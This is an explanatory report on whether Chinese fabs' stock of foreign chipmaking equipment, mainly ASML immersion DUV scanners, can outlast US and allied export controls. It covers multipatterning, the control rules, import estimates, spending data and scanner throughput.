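# Can China's stock of foreign chipmaking equipment outlast export controls, and for how long?

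## What equipment is controlled, and what would it mean to outlast the controls?

The United States has restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China in steps since 2018, and the Netherlands and Japan joined it in 2023. The restrictions apply mainly to new sales, so Chinese fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers) kept the foreign machines they already had. Chinese companies also bought heavily before the first rules and between later rounds. Some of these fabs now use that equipment to make advanced chips, including chips for artificial intelligence. How long they can continue depends on how fast the machines wear out and who is still allowed to repair them. As of December 2026, the US Congress is considering the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allied countries to restrict servicing as well as sales.

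### Making a chip, layer by layer

Advanced chips are made on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Engineers build transistors and then wiring on each wafer in dozens of patterned layers, and every layer requires roughly the same sequence of machines. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film of metal or insulator, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography scanner then shines light through a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern, and projects a shrunken image onto the resist, one small rectangle at a time until it has covered the wafer. A developing chemical washes away part of the resist. An etch tool, usually using plasma, removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it, which leaves the pattern in the film. Cleaning tools remove the residue before the next film goes on.

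Inspection and measurement tools check the wafer during production for stray particles, lines of the wrong width, and bad overlay, meaning that one printed pattern is misaligned with the one beneath it. Overlay errors of a few nanometres can break a connection or cause a short circuit, and enough of them will sharply reduce the yield, the share of chips on the wafer that work.

Chipmaking equipment accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital spending on an advanced fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), testimony to Congress by a former White House official who wants the controls tightened. Five companies hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Export controls on this equipment are possible because the market is so concentrated.

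### How a DUV scanner makes a 7-nanometre chip

Engineers name each generation of chip process, or node, with a number of nanometres, but the number is a label, not a measured size. The size that matters for the scanner is the pitch, the distance from one line to the next. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 analysis by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives the tightest wiring pitch at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as 64 nanometres for its 16-nanometre node, 40 for its 7-nanometre node and 28 for its 5-nanometre node.

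How fine a scanner can print follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

The smallest feature a scanner can print in a single exposure is CD = k1 × λ / NA. For evenly spaced lines, CD is half the pitch. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k1 covers everything else about the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best scanners China has been able to buy, immersion DUV scanners, project deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a film of water, which raises NA to 1.35. At the minimum k1, their smallest possible feature is about 36 nanometres, a pitch of roughly 71. A single exposure therefore cannot print the 40-nanometre pitch of a 7-nanometre chip, or even the 64-nanometre pitch of the 16-nanometre node. EUV scanners, which only ASML makes and China has never received, use light of 13.5 nanometres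 and can print a 40-nanometre pitch in a single exposure.

Multipatterning gets around the limit by splitting one layer into several rounds of work. SemiAnalysis treats one version, self-aligned quadruple patterning, as the furthest economic stretch of a DUV scanner. The scanner first prints lines at a pitch of 160 nanometres, four times the final pitch of 40, which is an easy exposure (k1 is 0.56). A deposition tool then coats the lines with an even film, and an etch tool removes the film from the flat surfaces, leaving only thin walls on the two sides of each line. Another etch removes the original lines, so that two walls stand where there was one line, at half the pitch. Repeating this with the walls as the starting lines halves the pitch again.

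Almost all the extra work in this technique is deposition, etching and cleaning, so a fab that moves from 28-nanometre to 7-nanometre chips needs many more machines for those steps to process the same number of wafers. It also needs more scanner time, because the technique produces only long parallel lines, which further exposures must cut into useful wiring. Each cut must land on a line about 20 nanometres wide without touching its neighbour, so a scanner's usefulness begins to depend on its overlay accuracy.

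The same arithmetic also applies below 7 nanometres. For the 28-nanometre pitch of a 5-nanometre chip, SemiAnalysis calculated a k1 of 0.391, which an immersion scanner can manage. Cost and yield set the practical limit. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes multipatterning as slow and expensive, with dramatically lower yields. A government that cares more about supply than price can tolerate many of these drawbacks. SemiAnalysis estimates that even doubling lithography costs on a 14-nanometre-class process would raise the cost of a wafer by only about 19 per cent.

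For AI, the quantity of chips matters as well as their quality. McGuire estimated that China's best AI chip in late 2025 had about a fifth of the processing power of the best American one, and expected the gap to widen. But CNAS points out that a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. This takes more electricity, which China is adding quickly. The number of 7-nanometre wafers Chinese fabs can produce therefore largely determines how much domestically made computing power China has.

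### What the rules cover

The line that US controls try to hold runs through a legal definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, defines "advanced-node integrated circuits" as any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) at a node of 16/14 nanometres or less, or with non-planar transistors, the kind that stand up from the wafer surface;
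- NAND memory, used for storage, with 128 layers or more (McGuire's testimony has 144, but the regulation has 128);
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less.

In December 2024 the Bureau replaced the DRAM test with limits on memory cell area and memory density, because manufacturers could fit in far more memory, partly by stacking chips, without reaching the 18-nanometre threshold.

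The sales controls themselves arrived in this order:

- 2018: The US government put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker, on the Entity List, the list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The company nearly went out of business.
- 2019: The Dutch government, at American urging, withheld permission for ASML to ship EUV scanners to China.
- 2020: The United States listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.
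- October 2022: The United States restricted a set of advanced tools for the whole of China, and restricted US equipment of any kind for fabs that make advanced chips.
- 2023: Japan (July) and the Netherlands (September) began to require licences for advanced tools. In October the United States lengthened its own list, mostly with etch, deposition and cleaning machines, and added thresholds for scanners.
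- September 2024: The Dutch government extended its licensing to two older immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.
- December 2024: The United States extended its controls to many foreign-made tools and singled out a group of advanced Chinese fabs for the strictest treatment.
- April 2026: The Commerce Department sent letters to toolmakers, reportedly including Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, halting some shipments to two sites of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker.

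The letters of April 2026 were not announced in a published rule. Newsmax, carrying a Reuters report, described them as "is-informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on the companies that receive them without the slow process of writing a regulation. One of the two sites, Fab 6 in Shanghai, is a 28/22-nanometre plant, according to its operator's website. Reuters' sources said that research on a 7-nanometre process had begun there in 2025, with help from a Huawei-backed toolmaker.

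Two other US measures of 2026 concern advanced chips, not chipmaking equipment. Guidance that the Bureau issued on 31 May covers exports of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, according to the National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). The interim rule that took effect on 19 November covers remote access to advanced chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes four parts of the rule, and the one closest to chipmaking tightens the checks that contract chipmakers and packaging firms must make on their customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the same changes and no control on tool sales.

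The November rule still affects the equipment question indirectly, by putting more demand on China's stock of machines. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reported that several Chinese designers of AI chips responded to the rule by stressing their reliance on domestic suppliers. One of them, Biren Technology, already has its chips made and packaged in China.

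### Banned for the country, or banned for the fab

A country-wide ban stops every buyer in China from getting a machine, while a fab-specific ban stops only certain buyers, so one Chinese company may be able to buy a machine that another cannot. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule covers scanners that can resolve features of 45 nanometres or less. By the formula above, with k1 at 0.25, that includes every modern immersion scanner and no dry one. The rule then uses a numerical overlay threshold to determine which kind of ban applies to each immersion scanner.

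| Scanner | Position in the US rules | Who in China may buy it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | Wavelength below 193 nm | Nobody |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Nobody |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.4 nm | Fabs not treated as advanced, with a Dutch licence |

The argument about loopholes centres on two scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. They are good enough for multipatterning at 7 nanometres, but they also have an ordinary use in 28-nanometre fabs. In December 2024 the Bureau moved them out of its strictest category, 3B001, into a new one, 3B993, which the law firm Blank Rome (2024) describes as being for tools released from the stricter controls. McGuire wants a countrywide ban on everything in 3B993, arguing that nobody can reliably police what a Chinese company does with a scanner once it has one. In both its 2023 and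 2024 rules, the Bureau defends its narrower approach by saying that controls should restrict advanced production while disrupting ordinary trade as little as possible.

One way Washington can regulate a Dutch machine is through its American content. US export law normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of it. For scanners in the NXT:1970i class, the 2023 rule cut the permitted share to zero when the machine was bound for advanced production, unless the exporting country controlled the same machine itself. The Dutch government began doing so in September 2024 and took over licensing.

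The other means of control is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to foreign goods that depend on American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied it to chipmaking tools in two forms. One covers tools on the country-wide list sent anywhere in China. The other covers a much longer list, which includes fairly ordinary equipment, when the customer is a fab marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Either form applies if the tool contains a chip made with American equipment. Since practically every fab in the world uses some American equipment, the Bureau tells exporters to treat any chip inside a tool as a warning sign that the rule applies.

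On paper, the American rule covers nearly every chipmaking machine in the world, but the Bureau exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and left their exports to their own governments. Despite the exemption, a Dutch company needs an American licence to ship an NXT:1980i from a warehouse in Malaysia to a Footnote 5 fab. Allied governments block some advanced tools for advanced Chinese fabs, but McGuire notes that they do not block ordinary tools and have mostly not restricted servicing. A fab that can buy nothing from Lam Research may still be able to buy a less advanced etch tool from Tokyo Electron.

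### Four ways to keep producing

There are four possible explanations for a Chinese fab still making 7-nanometre chips years after a control took effect, and each would call for a different response.

- *Outlasting*: the fab runs on equipment that it lawfully acquired before the control applied, with upkeep that breaks no control. A new ban on sales does nothing to this output. Only wear does, or a ban on servicing.
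- *Permitted purchase*: the fab buys machines, parts or services that the rules still allow. Tighter rules would end it.
- *Circumvention*: the fab gets controlled tools, parts or services in breach of a control, for instance through a front company or a third country. The remedy is enforcement.
- *Substitution*: the fab replaces foreign tools or parts with Chinese-made ones, which no export control can stop directly, although controls on components can slow the Chinese toolmakers.

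Some cases don't fit these definitions neatly. An ASML scanner from 2019 that ASML's own engineers repair in 2026 outlasts the controls, but relies on a permitted purchase. Under US rules, moving a tool inside China needs a new licence only if the move amounts to "a change in end use or end user", as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2024. A fab can therefore take a crated machine out of a warehouse and install it years later without a new licence, provided that the fab was the intended user when the machine left its country of origin. But if a company bought an American etch tool for a 28-nanometre line and then uses it for 7-nanometre production, the end use has changed, even if the machine never left the building. A lawful purchase can become circumvention in this way, and customs records would not show it.

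SMIC shows how outlasting, permitted purchases, substitution and circumvention can mix. According to McGuire, its subsidiary SMIC South housed China's largest 7-nanometre line in late 2025 and had by then lost all access to American technology. CNAS notes that a listed fab may keep using machines it bought before its listing, which is outlasting. McGuire reports that SMIC South continued to receive allied tools and maintenance, which were permitted purchases where allied rules allowed them. SMIC has also been testing an immersion scanner from a Chinese start-up, Yuliangsheng, which would be substitution if the machine reaches production. Circumvention has the least evidence of the four. CNAS writes that banned companies can obtain tools illegally from companies outside the ban, and McGuire regards SMIC's unlisted sister fabs as a diversion risk, but both points show only that circumvention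 is possible and do not trace a particular machine to SMIC South. A single wafer there could pass through a Dutch scanner from before the controls, a newer Japanese etch tool and a deposition chamber with a smuggled part, and the finished chip would look the same.

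## How much foreign equipment do Chinese chipmakers hold?

Chinese-owned fabs had imported about 343 immersion DUV scanners by the end of March 2026, according to the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. ASML built all of them, and more than half arrived in 2024 and 2025, after the United States and the Netherlands had begun restricting sales. For etch, deposition and inspection tools, the best available measure is spending. The U.S. House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in October 2025 that fabs in China spent about $38 billion with the world's five largest toolmakers in 2024, based on sales data it obtained from the companies.

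### Immersion scanners, year by year

ASML does not publish the number of its scanners in Chinese fabs, so outsiders have to estimate it. The most detailed estimate, 343, comes from a September 2026 CTS report by Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, and Saif Khan, who advised the White House and the Commerce Department on technology. They want a ban on all sales of immersion scanners to China, which gives them a reason to stress how large the fleet is. According to *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, a summary of the report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, they counted the machines that Chinese-owned fabs had imported since 2012. They left out foreign-owned fabs in China. They also did not subtract machines that fabs had since retired or re-exported, so the number still in use is probably somewhat lower than 343.

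The count covers only ASML machines, but this makes little difference. Nikon of Japan, the only other established maker of immersion scanners, had 1.3 per cent of the market in 2024 against ASML's 98.7 per cent, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

CTS estimates imports at about 90 scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025. McGuire estimates 15 to 20 a year for 2021 and 2022, and the AI Futures Project estimates about 180 in total from 2021 to 2024. Subtracting the 2021, 2022 and 2024 estimates from 180 leaves 50 to 60 for 2023.

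That accounts for 269 of the 343 scanners. The other 74 arrived either before 2021 or in the first three months of 2026. ASML sold 131 immersion scanners worldwide in 2025, or about 33 a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, and CTS estimates that China took 60 to 70 per cent of ASML's immersion shipments between early 2024 and early 2026. At those rates, no more than about 23 of the 74 would have arrived in 2026.

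| Period | Immersion scanners imported | China's share of ASML's immersion sales | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2020 | about 50–75 | no figure | Remainder of the CTS total |
| 2021 | 15–20 | no figure | McGuire |
| 2022 | 15–20 | 26% | McGuire; share from the House Select Committee on the CCP |
| 2023 | 50–60 | 45% | AI Futures Project total minus the other years; share from the House Select Committee on the CCP |
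| 2024 | about 90 | 70% | CTS and McGuire; share from the House Select Committee on the CCP |
| 2025 | 89 | 68% | CTS; share worked out by Tom's Hardware |
| January–March 2026 | up to about 23 | 60–70% | Remainder of the CTS total |
| All years | 343 | | CTS |

The 2024 figure is the most reliable in the table. The Committee took the number of machines sold to China from data it reviewed in its investigation, and the worldwide total from ASML's annual report. Seventy per cent of the 129 immersion scanners ASML sold that year is 90. McGuire's 2024 figure comes from the Committee's report, so the two are not independent.

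The 2023 figure of 50 to 60 scanners comes from subtracting rounded numbers, but two checks support it. If those scanners were 45 per cent of ASML's immersion sales, ASML sold between 111 and 133 worldwide in 2023, close to the 129 it sold a year later. The Committee also found that Chinese orders for one model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. If nearly all of the 90 scanners in 2024 were that model, Chinese fabs would have bought a little over 30 of them in 2023, along with 20 to 30 scanners of other models. CTS counts 28 scanners of the newer models that the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling to China in late 2023, which fits if most of them arrived in the last months before the ban. This match is only approximate because the Committee's figures are for orders and CTS's are for imports.

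The 2025 figure of 89 is less well supported. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can reconstruct it from ASML's published accounts, which give China's share of sales by value but don't break it down by type of machine. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, while the CTS count of immersion scanners hardly changed. Both could be true if Chinese fabs bought fewer of ASML's cheaper machines, or if ASML's sales to other countries grew. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, and the true number for 2025 could be some way below 89.

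### Why purchases rose so fast

Some of the rise after 2022 came from late deliveries of earlier orders. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in October 2023 that the company had filled significantly less than half of its Chinese customers' orders over the previous two years because worldwide demand exceeded what it could supply. When customers elsewhere postponed their purchases, ASML shipped the delayed Chinese orders. Some other toolmakers gave the Committee a similar explanation for their sales.

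Wennink was talking about all of ASML's systems. If the same rate applied to immersion scanners, China, which received 30 to 40 of them in 2021 and 2022, would still have had at least that many on order. A backlog of that size could explain most of the increase in 2023, but only a small part of the 179 scanners that followed in 2024 and 2025.

Fear of further controls explains more of those later purchases. CTS dates the sharp acceleration to the Dutch announcement of 2023, which showed Chinese buyers that even permitted models might later be restricted. But 28-nanometre fabs also routinely use the NXT:1980i, and China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, according to a December 2026 article in the Hindustan Times. Import totals do not separate machines bought to expand 28-nanometre production from those bought in case of a ban.

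### Larger and vaguer numbers

Several of these sources write "DUV machines" without saying whether they mean only immersion scanners. The term also covers dry scanners, which project the same kinds of light through air and print the coarser layers of a chip. The Committee's data make it possible to check which the sources mean. ASML sold 418 lithography systems worldwide in 2024, and China bought 59 per cent of them, or about 247. None were EUV machines and about 90 were immersion scanners, so about 157 were dry.

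Chinese fabs therefore bought more DUV machines of all types in 2024 alone than the AI Futures Project counts for 2021 to 2024 together, so its figure of 180 must cover only immersion scanners. The Hindustan Times estimate that Chinese fabs had "at least 340 DUV machines" in December 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2023, must also refer to immersion scanners. The table above gives about 140 to 165 of them at the end of 2023, and the CTS count of 343 is more than double that. The newspaper doesn't name the source of its estimate, but it is probably the CTS count, rounded down.

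Two much larger figures that still circulate are not estimates of the immersion fleet. In 2023, several outlets reported that ASML had 1,400 DUV machines in China and would have 600 there by 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (2023) traces both figures to an interview with Shen Bo, ASML's manager for China. ASML told the website that the 600 was a mistranslation of the number of DUV machines it aimed to be able to build each year, worldwide, by 2025 or 2026. The 1,400 did count machines in China, but it included both scanners and metrology machines, which measure the printed patterns rather than print them. Shen did not say how many were scanners.

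### Running, idle or still in crates

Some scanners imported into China may be sitting in underused fabs or warehouses, but published estimates of working machines are close to the import total. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026), summarising the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, reported in October that more than 300 were thought to be running. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) gives an estimate of 350 in operation, worth over $25 billion. Its writer, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, opposes the MATCH Act, while CTS supports the restrictions in the bill, but they agree on the size of the fleet.

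That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither estimate of running machines comes with a method. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how many of the more capable imported scanners are operating. An estimate of 350 in operation can exceed the 343 imported only if it includes scanners in foreign-owned fabs or deliveries after March 2026. It may be the import total, rounded up and described as working machines.

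Deliveries continued after March 2026, but more slowly. China's share of ASML's system sales fell to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 per cent in the second. HeadTopics' *ASML und China* summarises research by the broker Bernstein, which estimates that China needs about 150 immersion scanners across 2025 and 2026. Since 89 were delivered in 2025, meeting that need in full would take about 60 more in 2026 and bring China's total to between 380 and 400 by the end of the year. Bernstein's figure is for demand, and China's falling share of ASML's sales suggests that deliveries will not fully meet it. The evidence supports a range of 340 to 400 for December 2026, with the lower half more likely.

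The best-known claim about stored machines is a September 2026 Financial Times report that China's two largest memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, had acquired enough ASML scanners to cover three years of planned expansion. Clubic's *RAM : CXMT et YMTC ont accumulé en masse des machines DUV d'ASML* attributes the three-year figure to a single Financial Times source. Both companies are expanding quickly. CXMT has about 10 per cent of the world DRAM market, while YMTC has about 14 per cent of the NAND market and plans to double its output.

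Publications that repeated the story disagree about whether the companies already have the machines. Hardwareluxx's *China hortet ASML-Technik* describes machines already held, while *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), from Taiwan's 自由時報, describes machines bought in large numbers. Clubic refers to accumulated machines in its text but to ordered ones in a heading. The difference matters because a sales ban can only stop machines that ASML has not yet shipped.

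Bernstein analysts considered a ban by the United States and its allies on all sales of immersion scanners after a 300-day transition. They estimated that ASML could build about 140 scanners in that time, and that China could assemble 150 to 200 for its expansion by adding existing machines that are not fully used. The difference suggests that the spare capacity already in China is equivalent to only about 10 to 60 scanners.

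The three-year reserve described by the Financial Times's source is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's estimates. Bernstein expects Chinese production of DRAM, NAND and advanced logic to need about 220 more immersion scanners in 2027 and 2028. Even if CXMT and YMTC accounted for only a third of that, they would need about 73, more than Bernstein's estimate of spare capacity in the whole country. The source may have counted machines on order, or the two companies may be planning to grow more slowly than Bernstein expects. Bernstein may also have missed machines still in their crates, since its estimate of spare capacity covers underused installed machines.

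Customs data also leave it unclear whether CXMT has built up a large reserve. CNA's *China's home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* cites Bank of America figures showing that Anhui, the province where CXMT has its headquarters, imported $226 million of chipmaking equipment in March 2026. Lithography made up 57 per cent of that, or about $129 million. CTS estimates that Chinese fabs paid more than $13 billion for the 179 scanners of 2024 and 2025, or about $73 million each. At that price, Anhui's lithography imports in March were worth less than two scanners. The monthly average in the second half of 2025 was less than half the March figure. If CXMT built up a large reserve, most of it did not enter through Anhui in those months. It could have arrived earlier, or at the company's other sites in Beijing and Shanghai.

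Whatever its size, a reserve for three years of expansion limits only how long CXMT and YMTC could keep adding lines with imported machines. The lines they already run would not stop when the spare scanners were used up.

### Which models, and which companies

Nearly four-fifths of the scanners that CTS counted are of one type.

| Model | Scanners imported | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
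| NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i, NXT:2100i | 28 | No sales to China since the Dutch restrictions of 2023 |
| NXT:1980i | about 270 | Sales need a Dutch licence, which the government grants case by case |
| Older immersion models | about 45 | Few new sales; ASML has retired some of these models |

Accounts of the CTS report differ slightly on the 28 scanners in the top row. Tom's Hardware lists 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i, while Lianhe Zaobao lists them as NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The Committee's report confirms that China bought all three models. According to Tom's Hardware, ASML never sold a machine named exactly "NXT:1980i", and the count under that name probably combines the original NXT:1980Di with the newer, faster NXT:1980Fi. The NXT:1980Di is easy to find second-hand, so a count based on ASML's new sales would miss any used machines that Chinese fabs bought from other owners.

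The fleet is young, with about half of its scanners (179) dating from 2024 and 2025. None of those is more than three years old as of December 2026. The 28 newest models are the hardest to replace because their owners cannot legally buy another.

Estimating how much of the fleet each company holds is much harder. The Dutch government has not explained how it decides which Chinese fabs may receive an NXT:1980i. The Committee named many of each toolmaker's 30 largest Chinese customers from 2022 to 2024 but did not publish how many machines each one bought. A company on ASML's list has almost certainly bought scanners, since ASML sells little else.

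| Group | Evidence of purchases |
|---|---|
| SMIC | SMIC Beijing was a leading customer of all five toolmakers. Other SMIC companies, including SMIC Shenzhen, SMIC Shanghai and SMIC South, were leading customers of four of them. |
| Fabs linked to Huawei | SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn were leading customers of all five. Pengxinwei (PXW) was a leading customer of ASML and Tokyo Electron only. |
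| YMTC | A leading customer of all five. |
| CXMT | A customer of four of the five. Its sister company in Beijing, CXJD, bought from all five. |
| Hua Hong | Indirect evidence only: its Fab 6 in Shanghai works at 28/22 nanometres, which normally takes immersion scanners. |

Huawei, which designs phones, telecoms equipment and AI chips, does not formally own most of the fabs in the second row. An investment agency of the Shenzhen city government owns SwaySure, PST and PXW, but the Committee considers them part of a network that Huawei directs. The regional pattern of imports fits this list. *China Analysis* (2026), a summary by the Canadian chip research firm TechInsights, reported in March that equipment imports were growing more slowly but becoming more concentrated in Shanghai, Beijing and Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen.

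The company that buys a machine may not be the one that uses it. McGuire listed newer SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, and Huawei-affiliated fabs such as Jing Peng Hi-Tech, that were still not on the US Entity List in November 2025. The national total is therefore a better guide to what China could do with its scanners than any breakdown by company.

### What Chinese fabs spent on everything else

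An advanced fab needs far more etch, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools than scanners. These tools come in so many types that a single count would mean little, but sales give a sense of the scale. According to the Committee, the five toolmakers earned $38 billion from China in 2024, which was 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. That puts the 2022 figure at about $23 billion. If spending in 2023 was at least as high as in 2022, the three-year total is more than $80 billion.

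McGuire's testimony gives an approximate split by company. The Committee's report also shows how much of the money came from Chinese firms that the US government had already restricted at the time of sale. It counts a firm as restricted if it was on the Entity List or either of two other US lists, which cover military ties and investment, so a sale to a restricted firm was not necessarily illegal or even subject to a licence.

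| Toolmaker | Main products | Sales to China, 2024 | Sales to firms already restricted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | Lithography | over $11.5 billion | $2.98 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | Resist coating, etch, deposition, cleaning | over $5.5 billion | $1.23 billion |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA | Etch, deposition, cleaning, inspection | over $20 billion | $786 million |
| All five | | about $38 billion | about $5 billion |

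About $26 billion, or about 70 per cent of the total, went to the four companies other than ASML, which fits the heavy use of their tools in multipatterning. The data do not break this sum down by type of tool, because Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron each sell several types. Lam specialises in etch and deposition, so its sales are the closest to a separate figure for those tools. The Committee's percentages imply that Lam's revenue from China rose from about $4.4 billion in 2023 to $6.3 billion in 2024.

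American companies sold very little to restricted firms, as the last column of the table shows, and these sales fell by 56 per cent over two years, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled. The American figures understate how much equipment reached fabs that are now restricted, because they leave out sales to companies that were listed later, such as SwaySure and PST, which joined the Entity List only in December 2024. Lam earned $1.7 billion in 2023 and $3.7 billion in 2024 from companies that were on a US list by February 2025. The 2024 figure was 59 per cent of its Chinese revenue, while the share from companies already listed at the time fell to 7 per cent. Across four of the toolmakers, companies that the United States had restricted by early 2025 supplied 45 per cent of Chinese revenue from 2022 to 2024.

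The later date matters more for the size of the stock. A listed fab may keep the machines it already has, so an etch tool that SwaySure lawfully bought in mid-2024 still counts towards the stock. The Committee did not investigate whether any of the sales broke the law.

SMIC added to its stock lawfully even after it was listed. From 2021, when the US government was reviewing most of SMIC's orders case by case, two toolmakers applied for 262 licences to export to SMIC and its affiliates. By late 2024 the government had approved 149 and refused 27, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision. The Committee believes the approved equipment was very likely not the most advanced type. However, much ordinary equipment is also useful in an advanced fab, and the Committee's data do not identify the items.

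### How far the dollar figures can be trusted

Sales figures cover only what China bought in certain years. Estimating the stock from them would require adding the machines that fabs bought before 2022 and subtracting those they have since scrapped, and there is no public data for either. The figures also omit second-hand machines and purchases from smaller foreign suppliers. The companies' financial years differ, and the Committee converted euros and yen at fixed rates.

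The spending totals include maintenance and spare parts as well as machines. ASML's accounts allow a rough estimate of their share. The company sold €21.8 billion of systems worldwide in 2024, 41 per cent of them to China. China's portion comes to about $10.2 billion at the Committee's exchange rate, while McGuire puts ASML's total revenue from China at over $11.5 billion. The difference of about $1.3 billion is in line with the $1 billion to $1.5 billion that IO+ describes as the usual estimate of Chinese service revenue. So around a tenth of ASML's revenue from China was for keeping existing machines in use. The proportion may differ for other toolmakers.

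The figures may also include some foreign-owned fabs. The Committee describes the buyers as Chinese manufacturers, but its charts measure sales to chip plants in China, some of which are run by South Korean and Taiwanese companies. CTS excludes such plants from its scanner count, so the dollar and scanner totals may not cover quite the same buyers.

Spending is also a poor guide to the number of machines, because prices differ so much. At about $73 million each, the 90 immersion scanners of 2024 would have cost about $6.5 billion. That leaves about $3.7 billion for the 157 dry scanners and all of ASML's measuring equipment. The same sum could therefore represent a few machines that are essential for 7-nanometre chips or many that are not. The problem is worse for etch and deposition tools, because the Committee's data include revenue but not unit numbers.

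Scanners are of little use without etch and deposition machines, so the split in China's spending can show whether its fabs bought a balanced set of tools. ASML received about 30 per cent of what China spent with the five companies in 2024, and earned about 33 per cent of their combined revenue worldwide. The worldwide share includes EUV scanners, which cost far more and which China could not buy, so Chinese fabs spent more heavily on lithography than other buyers of comparable equipment. But they still spent more than twice as much on other tools as on lithography, which suggests that most of the scanners were going into working production lines rather than storage.

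## How many advanced chips can the existing machines make?

Making 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month takes between 9 and 27 immersion scanners, less than a tenth of the 340 to 400 that Chinese fabs probably own. The number needed depends on how intensively a fab can run each scanner and how many times each wafer passes through one. Scanners probably do not limit China's output of AI chips today.

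### What one scanner does in a year

Engineers count a scanner's work in passes, where one pass is a single exposure of one wafer. ASML raised the speed of its NXT:1980Di from 250 to 275 wafers an hour, according to *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* (de Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues, 2016). The newer NXT:1980Fi reaches 330, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*. These two models make up most of the Chinese fleet.

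The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, used these speeds in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026). It gave each machine a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year, which is the lower speed multiplied by every hour in the year:

275 × 8,760 = 2.41 million

No fab gets the full rated output from a scanner. ASML advertises uptime above 97 per cent for its TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di, but a machine that is up may still be waiting for wafers, changing masks or running tests. Scanners also run below their rated speed on layers that need more light or more alignment measurements.

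Two ASML milestones allow a better estimate. ASML's *Strong DUV demand drives solid Q1 results and confirms positive outlook* (2018) reported that its latest NXT machines could expose more than 6,000 wafers in a day, about 91 per cent of the ceiling. That figure is for a best day, and the average over a year is lower. When ASML (2010) announced the first scanners to pass 4,000 wafers in a day, it also described processing a million wafers in a year as a mark of distinction for a machine. That is an average of 2,740 a day, or 68 per cent of the 4,000-wafer record.

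If the same ratio holds for newer machines, a scanner with a best day of 6,000 passes averages about 4,100 a day, or 1.5 million a year. A Chinese fab could easily do worse, because the 2010 records came from dry scanners and only the busiest machines reached a million. A central estimate of 1.5 million seems reasonable, with 1.2 million (half the ceiling) as a cautious estimate and 2.2 million (if every day matched the scanner's best) as the practical maximum.

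### How often a 7-nanometre wafer passes through

SMIC has brought three versions of its 7-nanometre process to market. The first, N+1, was shipping by 2022. N+2 first appeared in 2023 in Huawei's Kirin 9000s phone processor, and N+3 in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030. Measurements suggest that N+3 is an advanced 7-nanometre process, though some accounts call it a 5-nanometre one. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took a Kirin 9030 apart for SemiAnalysis and found 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6, a late 7-nanometre process that uses EUV, has 107.7 million. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on a separate teardown, found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

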